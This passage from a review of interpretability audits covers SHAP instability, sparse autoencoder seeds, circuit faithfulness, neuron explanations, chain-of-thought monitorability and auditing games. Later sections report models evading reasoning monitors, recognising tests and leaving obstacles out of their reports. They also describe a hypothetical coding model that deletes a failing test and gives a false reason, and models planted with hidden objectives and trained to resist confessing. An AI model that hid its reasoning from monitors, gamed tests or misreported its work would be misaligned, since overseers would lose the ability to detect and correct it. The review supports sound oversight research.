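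They go further in some of their practical conclusions, saying that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination, such as a model's use of postcode in place of race, are no better than a coin flip when features are correlated. This applies when the auditor wants a conclusion about every model the lender might have trained and the two features are about equally important. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model should get the same ranking, apart from noise in the explainer.

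Their other results need more assumptions than the theorem itself:

| Result | Additional assumptions |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | None beyond the Rashomon property |
| Two features swap places half the time | The features are interchangeable in the data, and training favours neither |
| In boosted trees, the feature used first scores $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much as the other | A simplified formula for how often trees use each feature, and scores proportional to that use |
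| Averaging gives interchangeable features equal scores | The same, plus one proportionality constant for all models and equal turns at being used first |
| $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models are enough | Independent models and roughly normal score differences |

Lean can verify that the results follow from these assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. For a correlation of 0.9, the formula in the third row predicts that trees will use the first feature 5.26 times as often as the other feature. In experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The scores also weren't closely proportional to how often the trees used each feature.

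Bensmail's warning about "ghost explanations" applies here too, because the averaged explanation may match no model the lender could deploy. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining the models' predictions into one ensemble and explaining the ensemble instead. The two approaches can give very different results. If income raises one model's score for an applicant by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2, the average absolute importance is 0.2, but income has no effect on the averaged prediction.

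Paillard and colleagues mainly want to know which features matter in the world, such as which proteins predict disease. They argue that much of the error in importance scores comes from errors in the models, which averaging the scores can't remove. Averaging the models' predictions instead usually produces a more accurate model and therefore better estimates of importance. Caraker and colleagues object that a single large XGBoost model had the least reproducible explanations in their tests. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because that model was one long sequence of trees, while Paillard and colleagues combine separately trained models.

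For SHAP, the two approaches can be reconciled. Shapley values are additive across models, so if every model uses the same background cases, the average of their signed SHAP scores is exactly the SHAP explanation of their averaged output. A lender that deployed the averaged model could give applicants an explanation that was both more stable and faithful to the model in use. This doesn't work if the auditor takes absolute values before averaging.

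Another option is to reduce the differences between the models themselves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. Its method fixes a library of concepts before training and forces every model to compute its output from those concepts. The models then share the same concepts, though they may still weight them differently.

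The most useful audit report on a deployed model would give the model's own scores, because those describe the system under review, and identify the pairs of features that often swap ranks when the developer retrains. For debugging, Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the single model's SHAP scores and a warning about instability alongside the average. In the loan example, the auditor could report that income was the top reason in the current model but that the debt-to-income ratio ranked above it in 34% of retrained models.

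## Do these checks carry over to large language models?

Feature attributions can score the words of a prompt just as they score the pixels of a scan, and the CamemBERT experiments showed that for text classifiers these scores vary with the training seed. But a large language model may read fifty pages and write a thousand words in reply, and an auditor would get little use from a separate heatmap of those pages for each word of the reply. Audits of these models rely more on accounts of which internal parts of the model produced an output, and on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

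Explanations drawn from a large language model's internals and from its chain of thought both bring new problems. Researchers often train a second network to describe the internals, so the description may vary with that network's random seed. The model under review writes its own chain of thought, and each round of training can change how much it reveals about the model's reasoning.

### A second network with its own seed

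Each layer of a language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list are often hard to interpret because they respond to several things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

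Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\sigma$ sets most of the entries of $f(x)$ to zero, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few entries of $f(x)$ active. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries, while a ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on their total size. Researchers call each column of the dictionary a *feature*, which in this literature means a direction in the model's activations, not a part of the input. They look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name such as "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency".

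Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. An SAE's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

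Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, and the figure fell to 30% for a much larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. All of this variation is explainer noise, because the language model stayed the same.

More seeds helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. These unmatched features were not just noise. One had a similarity of only 0.10 to the feature it was paired with, yet it responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately which texts would activate it. So if an auditor searches one SAE for a feature about deceiving users and finds none, they have learned little, because another seed might have produced one.

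### A matching score of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat agreement across seeds as a basic requirement, and measure it with the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $n$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}$$

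where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. The score is 1 if the second dictionary contains the same directions in another order. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues reached 0.80.

This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems. PW-MCC is an average, while Paulo and Belrose counted features above a cut-off. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the PW-MCC would be 0.80, but only 50% would count as shared. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree better. Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE to give the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable than to what an auditor would find in an SAE someone else trained.

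The two groups disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity, while Song and colleagues got their best scores with TopK and a close variant. They used different layers, scores and tuning, so neither result is conclusive. An auditor can't infer stability from the type of SAE and would have to train at least two SAEs to measure it.

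PW-MCC needs a null baseline too. Two dictionaries of 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M would score at most about 0.15, so 0.80 is far above chance. Random directions score much higher in very small spaces. They would score roughly 0.6 in one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, which used 16 features in eight dimensions. The ReLU SAE's score of 0.63 against the known features in that test was therefore barely above chance, while the TopK SAE's 0.97 was well above it.

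Agreement depended heavily on how often a feature was active.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Feature pairs with higher similarity also tended to be closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature in a pair, then rate from 1 to 10 how alike the two descriptions were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged a rating of 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

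They answer several objections. One is that an SAE is only a convenient way of dividing up the activations, so nobody should expect a unique result. They reply that a convenient division is more useful if it is also stable. Another is that demanding stability would stifle exploration. They concede that a single run is fine for exploring, but not for claims about causes or safety, which are the kind an auditor makes.

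### Different features, same space

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile the two views. They estimated for each feature the probability that an independently trained SAE would contain a similar one, across many seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and to preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

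Unstable features can also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one SAE has three features at right angles to one another, and another SAE has features that point along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) relative to them. These are also at right angles, and both sets can describe the same activations. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so all six would be orphans at a cut-off of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic model, where SAEs recovered the space spanned by a group of true features but divided it up differently with each seed.

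When single features don't match, an auditor can therefore compare groups of features instead. This helps less with rare behaviour. A feature that is active once in a million tokens has little effect on average, but its average effect is the wrong measure if it responds to the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Auditors most want to find features like this, and they may be among the least reproducible.

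Comparing checkpoints is harder still. If an auditor trains a new SAE for each checkpoint, half the features could differ because of the seed alone. Using the same seed throughout hides this problem without removing it. Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that other researchers' success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on that shared seed. To measure the noise floor, an auditor has to compare SAEs trained with different seeds on one checkpoint.

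### Circuits and what replaces the missing parts

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a task. The components are mainly attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process it at each position. A standard task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

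Researchers test whether a circuit is faithful by *ablating* everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with uninformative ones, and measuring how much of the full model's performance remains. This is the sufficiency test applied inside the model, and researchers must again choose the replacement values.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) varied that decision for the known IOI circuit. *Mean ablation* uses a component's average activation over a set of reference prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its activation on one randomly chosen prompt. Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness scores, but the difference was significant only when the experiment removed whole components, not the connections between them. Mean-ablation scores also rose steadily with the number of reference prompts. Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%, which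 are hard to interpret as percentages. A circuit can score above 100% if the removed parts made the full model less likely to give the right answer.

The paper concludes that with a different ablation method, researchers might have found a different circuit and so given a different account of how the model does the task. As with the tests of feature attributions, part of the disagreement may arise because the methods test different things. A resampled activation carries misleading information about another prompt, while an averaged one mostly carries none, so resampling is the stricter test. Readers can't check a circuit's reported faithfulness unless the report names the ablation method and the reference prompts.

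### Do circuits survive further training?

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) provided encouraging early evidence. It followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For IOI, individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Circuits were more stable in the larger models, but the components of some circuits still changed substantially late in training.

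*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covered a longer period, using ten checkpoints from OLMo-2-1B's training on roughly four trillion tokens. It found circuits with a method related to Integrated Gradients and tracked *reuse*, which reflects how consistently a task's examples depend on the same components.

| Task | Reuse over most of the main training stage |
|---|---|
| IOI | 19–26% |
| Addition | 7–19% |
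| Two sets of multiple-choice questions | 0–15% |
| True-or-false logic | 0–7% |

Reuse was between 44% and 67% in the first 32 billion tokens of training. Most of the fall came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, a range that the Pythia study only partly covered. By about four trillion tokens, the logic task had no common circuit, so an auditor has nothing to compare between checkpoints.

Reuse changed again during the last stage of training, on curated data, rising to 30–33% on one of the multiple-choice tasks and falling to 7% on IOI. Developers run this stage shortly before release, so a circuit that an auditor found a few weeks earlier may not describe the released model.

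The study is less clear on whether the circuits were necessary. On three of the tasks, the model was close to guessing for most of training, so removing a circuit could not lower accuracy much. OLMo-2-1B also has only 272 components at this level of detail, and removing a few at random substantially hurt performance. Without a comparison to random removals, almost any circuit would have looked important.

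A stricter control is a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that feature attribution, SAEs and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found what looked like brain responses. In a remedy similar to the parameter-randomisation check, the auditor repeats the whole analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model and reports only findings that stand out against that baseline.

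### The model's own neurons

If much of the instability comes from training a second network, one solution is to do without that network, as several groups argued in 2026. Researchers had mostly given up on explaining neurons, the individual units in an MLP layer, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons could be as sparse as circuits built from SAE features.

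In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

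Neurons make an audit easier to reproduce because two auditors with the same model have the same neurons, while two auditors who each train an SAE get different features. Neurons also keep their positions during training, so an auditor can compare neuron 2,760 of layer 28 before and after fine-tuning without first matching neurons between the two models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base versions in this way to find the neurons behind new behaviour.

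Even when the neuron is fixed, its explanation can change, because someone still has to describe what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the description changed with the texts used. In their own example, a neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. He also describes neurons whose jobs grow during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", so an auditor who labelled it early would have an outdated label for the right neuron.

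Explanations in terms of neurons may also become very long. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

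Comparing neurons removes the effect of the explainer's seed, but not that of the language model's seed. If someone retrains the model from a different seed, there is no reason to expect the neuron in the same position to do the same thing as before.

### Testing written reasoning with a hint

A chain of thought is easy to read, and its plausibility is usually high. The standard test of its faithfulness plants a cause that the auditor knows about:

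1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a note that an expert chose C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose that 100 of 500 answers switch and 40 of those chains of thought mention the hint, giving a score of 40%. But models sample their words at random, so some answers would have changed anyway. If ten answers change to the same wrong options in a second run without the hint, the hint caused only about 90 of the switches, and the score is closer to 44%. An auditor should measure this noise floor with repeated runs.

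The count also depends on how "acknowledges" is defined. A model may write that the expert's note favours C, say it will work out the answer itself, and then make a mistake that leads to C. A lenient definition would count this as an acknowledgement, but a strict one would not.

Adding a sentence disturbs the input less than blacking out part of it, so this test is cleaner than most removal tests. But it covers only the cause the auditor planted. A model that reports following hints may still omit other influences, and a model trained on this kind of test may have learned to mention hints in particular.

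### From faithfulness to monitorability

Auditors may not need complete faithfulness for safety work. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If a coding model writes that it will delete a failing test and gives a false reason, its reasoning is unfaithful about the motive but still enough for an auditor to catch the deletion.

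To score monitorability, evaluators put a model in situations where it can misbehave, determine whether it did, and give its chain of thought to a monitor, usually another language model. They then compare the monitor's verdicts with what the model did. Multiplying the share of bad runs the monitor catches by the share of good runs it clears gives a score that rewards both. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores 0 because it clears no good ones.

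The score depends on both the model and the monitor, since a better monitor can extract more from the same text. An auditor comparing checkpoints must therefore keep the monitor and the test situations fixed. A model that writes more also has more chances to reveal something, so OpenAI compares its models at equal output lengths.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives nearly thirty pages to the subject, including an outside evaluation by AISI. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, describes two kinds of test. In non-adversarial tests, which are closer to ordinary use, OpenAI did not interfere with the model's signals to the monitor. In adversarial tests, which are closer to a worst case, it pushed the model to evade monitoring.

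### How training and new models change it

Misbehaviour is rare in good models, so measuring monitorability directly takes many test runs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two proxies instead. *No-CoT capability* is how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning. If a model can plan a harmful action this way, the plan need not appear in its written reasoning. *CoT controllability* is how far a model can shape its written reasoning when asked to. A model would have to shape that reasoning to hide something in it.

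The two proxies rose for different reasons. No-CoT capability increased with some architecture changes and as base models' *perplexity* fell, meaning that they predicted text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. Perplexity is the most awkward of these causes for developers because lowering it is a main purpose of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link and asked all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

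OpenAI's releases in 2026 show how quickly such a property can change. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across leading models and treated this as reassuring. By September, controllability had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to figures that Forkast took from Astra's card. Astra reportedly runs its internal layers repeatedly before it writes each word, which allows more unwritten reasoning. OpenAI called the fall in monitorability "substantial" in the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

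OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves less can still leave more cases undetected if its reasoning reveals less. For example, if the old model misbehaved in 20 of 10,000 tasks and a monitor caught 90% of the cases, two would go undetected. If the new model misbehaved in ten and the monitor caught 60%, four would go undetected. The flags also come from a monitor, so the lower count could partly reflect less revealing reasoning, unless the monitor relies mainly on the model's actions.

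OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later, continues the trend. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This resembles failing a hint test, because the model's account omits a relevant fact that the evaluators know. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so Mowshowitz argues that equal scores are bad news because they are less likely to hold outside the tests. Together, the two cards report that OpenAI's newest models could evade monitors of their reasoning in some adversarial tests, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than GPT-6 Astra.

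Evidence from outside the company supports this. AISI's own pre-release testing tracks the properties that monitoring depends on, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. However, each generation is a single training run, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between copies of Astra trained with different seeds, although a rise from 16% to 61% is hard to attribute to chance.

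### Should developers track monitorability during training?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitorability a fragile opportunity and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In practice, a developer would score monitorability on a fixed set of situations at regular checkpoints, as with explanation drift, and look for the training stage that caused any fall. OpenAI's work on the two proxies is a version of this.

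One objection is that a tracked score soon becomes a target. If developers train a model until a monitor reads its reasoning favourably, the model may learn to write reassuring text instead of behaving well, and the score would go up as its value as evidence went down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way round this. Their extra training stage uses no monitor. It rewards a chain of thought $C$ for carrying information about the model's own output $Y$, which for a given prompt is

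$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in the sense of information theory. The reward is highest when someone who has read the reasoning can predict an otherwise uncertain output. They tried it on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning (one compressed, one trained to get past a monitor and one fine-tuned on synthetic documents), and monitorability improved in all three.

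This is promising, but a chain of thought can predict an output without explaining it. If a model begins its reasoning with "I will answer C", a reader can predict the answer but learns nothing about the hint that led to it. The method may therefore be more useful to monitors that look for harmful outputs than to an auditor who wants to know what caused an output.

A second objection is that if better text prediction itself makes models harder to monitor, a developer who acts on the measurements may have to accept a weaker model, while competitors may not. Taking the measurements without acting on them is less of a burden, and it at least shows an auditor when a safety argument based on the chain of thought no longer holds.

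Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning has much value left to protect, and expects it to be of little use soon in the cases that matter. OpenAI still calls preserving it a core goal, but says its results show the need for audits that go beyond the chain of thought. If Mowshowitz is right, measuring the decline in these monitors' value becomes more important, because developers still rely on them.

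### Which checks transfer

Most of the earlier checks have a counterpart, but few carry over unchanged.

| Check for feature attributions | For a model's internals | For written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or keeping features | Ablation, with the method stated | Adding a hint |
| Comparing explanations | PW-MCC, after matching the features | Comparing rates over many runs, since the wording always varies |
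| Noise floor | SAEs with several seeds on one checkpoint | Repeated runs of one checkpoint |
| Randomising the parameters | The same analysis on a random network | No counterpart, since a random network writes nonsense |
| Localisation | Planted behaviour with a known cause | The planted hint |
| Drift on a probe set | The same neurons at each checkpoint | Monitorability at each checkpoint, with a fixed monitor |
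| Retraining with new seeds | Only in small models | Only in small models |

The most serious loss is the retraining check in the last row. The estimates of instability for tabular models came from 20 to 200 retrainings per dataset. Training even OLMo-2-1B, which is very small by current standards, took about four trillion tokens, so 20 retrainings would take 80 trillion tokens. By comparison, training one of Song and colleagues' SAEs took 500 million tokens, one eight-thousandth of a single OLMo run. Frontier models are far larger than OLMo, and training one can occupy thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. An outside auditor would also need the developer's data and code. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 75 days apart, so a newer model could easily be released before a retraining study was finished.

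An auditor can still vary the seed in steps that need little compute, namely training the SAE, sampling answers, or running a short final round of fine-tuning. None of these shows what a different pretraining run would have produced. An auditor could instead retrain a family of small models and extrapolate, but stability doesn't change consistently with model size. Circuits in the Pythia models became more stable as the models grew, while SAE features in Paulo and Belrose's larger models agreed less across seeds.

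## Do explanations help reviewers find defects?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and stability and still not help its reader. In practice, auditors need to know whether reviewers who see explanations catch more faulty models than reviewers who don't. Researchers test this by building models with known faults.

### Planting a defect

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Train one model with a known defect, such as relying on a hospital's tag in an X-ray, and another without it.
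2. Confirm that the first model has the defect, for example by adding the tag to other X-rays and checking that its predictions change.
3. Show some reviewers the predictions and the explanations, and show others only the predictions.
4. Ask each reviewer whether to approve the model, and compare the groups.

The experiment also needs a sound model because explanations may simply make reviewers more suspicious. Suppose reviewers without explanations reject 40% of defective models and 20% of sound ones, while reviewers with explanations reject 70% and 50%. Detection and false alarms have both risen by 30 percentage points, and the reviewers are no better at telling defective models from sound ones.

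It also helps to give a third group a placebo, such as a heatmap from a different image. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that most explanations increase user satisfaction regardless of quality, so doing better than no explanation proves little. Adding extra material to explanations, such as accuracy statistics, can have a similar effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a biased model. The experiment varied the amount of extra material and found that it led to unjustified support for the model.

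### Dog breeds and hospital tags

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs with the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings.

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
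|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The model that relied on the background was harder to judge. Most testers said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. So the maps contained evidence of the defect, but testers did not reliably make the right decision from it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might depend less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

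Their follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had 200 participants, including a group that saw only predictions. Some participants received a warning that the model might rely on irrelevant signals, and the others did not. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. The table again gives median ratings.

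| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV explanations clearly rejected the defective model. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped unwarned participants somewhat, since both left the sound model's rating unchanged and lowered the defective model's by a point, to 3, though that is still not a rejection. The influential training images lowered both models' ratings, as in the example of general suspicion above. The medians are also noisy, since the defective model scored higher than the sound one among participants who were warned but saw only predictions.

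A saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without it and see no direct sign of the problem. Maps of X-rays with the tag can wrongly suggest that a sound model relies on it. In a task that estimated age from hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the defective model, depending on the explainer, but it also reached 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound model. None of the explainers reliably revealed a model that relied on a blurred background.

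*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explainers may reveal unknown spurious signals after all. It compares explanations from models with and without the spurious signal. A measurable difference shows that the explanations carry information about the defect, but an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

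Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled the accuracy of the explanations. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A peak or valley somewhere in each chart determined its class, and the explanation was a heatmap marking that feature. They shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and a different group of participants saw each version. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

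| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The drop between 85% and 70% was statistically significant, while the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Below 70%, there was little room for a further drop. Improving a faithfulness score may therefore not help readers if the explanation is still too inaccurate to use. The 70% figure applies only to this task, so auditors shouldn't adopt it as a pass mark.

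Even with fully correct heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 correctly described the pattern the AI used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their success only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out. The participants were members of the public who typically spent 12 minutes on the study, and a trained auditor might learn more from the same heatmaps.

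### Quality scores and human judgement

Auditors could avoid many of these user studies if computed scores matched human judgement. Baer and colleagues review earlier research that found no clear link between correctness metrics and people's performance on image tasks. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) looked at explanations that describe what would have changed a decision, such as having 15% less debt. Common metrics agreed only weakly with people's ratings of these explanations, and combining more metrics often made the ratings harder to predict.

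Language models' ratings of explanations come closer to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.693 in *XAI-Arena* (2026). But faithfulness was one of the qualities rated, and a judge that agrees with people will tend to reward plausibility rather than faithfulness. The nine researchers interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) saw automated scoring as increasingly popular but had concerns about how to interpret the scores and check whether they reflect real quality. One professor's solution was to compare the automated scores with human ratings of a small sample, which an auditor could also do.

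REX, a method by Stradiotti and colleagues, combines computed scores with human ratings. It trains a second model, the *rejector*, to estimate an explanation's quality from its feature scores, faithfulness and stability. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation, and leaves the decision to a person.

Researchers tested REX against human judgements using a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. Five people rated the SHAP explanation for each of 1,050 shots. REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 53% for an existing measure of plausibility, adapted for the task, and 46% for the model's confidence in its prediction. Confidence therefore did not help identify good explanations. REX might be less accurate in practice, because the researchers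 had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed.

REX did better on five other datasets, with scores from 67% to 99%. However, the quality labels in those datasets came partly from the same faithfulness and stability measurements that REX received as inputs, and the human ratings were simulated.

A rejector can also hide defects from an auditor. One trained on doctors' ratings would probably withhold the heatmap that exposed a classifier relying on text printed on a scan. This is sensible in everyday use, because the case goes to a doctor, but an auditor should read the withheld explanations first.

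### Auditing games

Researchers plant defects in language models in a similar way. In an *auditing game*, they train a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Anthropic ran a game with a model that tried to exploit errors in its reward system and had been trained to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompting attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

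Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare tools more systematically. It has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four copies of the same model, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then gave each copy one of two kinds of training to resist confessing. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 resulting models 16 times with each set of tools. Some of the success rates are shown below.

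| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

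The three best tools only need to control the model's input and read its output. They use a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use the model's internals helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they did worse than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, and 15 with generated openings.

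None of the tools searched the training data, so AuditBench doesn't measure what that access would add. The closest alternative to searching the data was asking the model to write the user's messages. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and when it wrote messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model, while none of the tools that used the model's internals helped.

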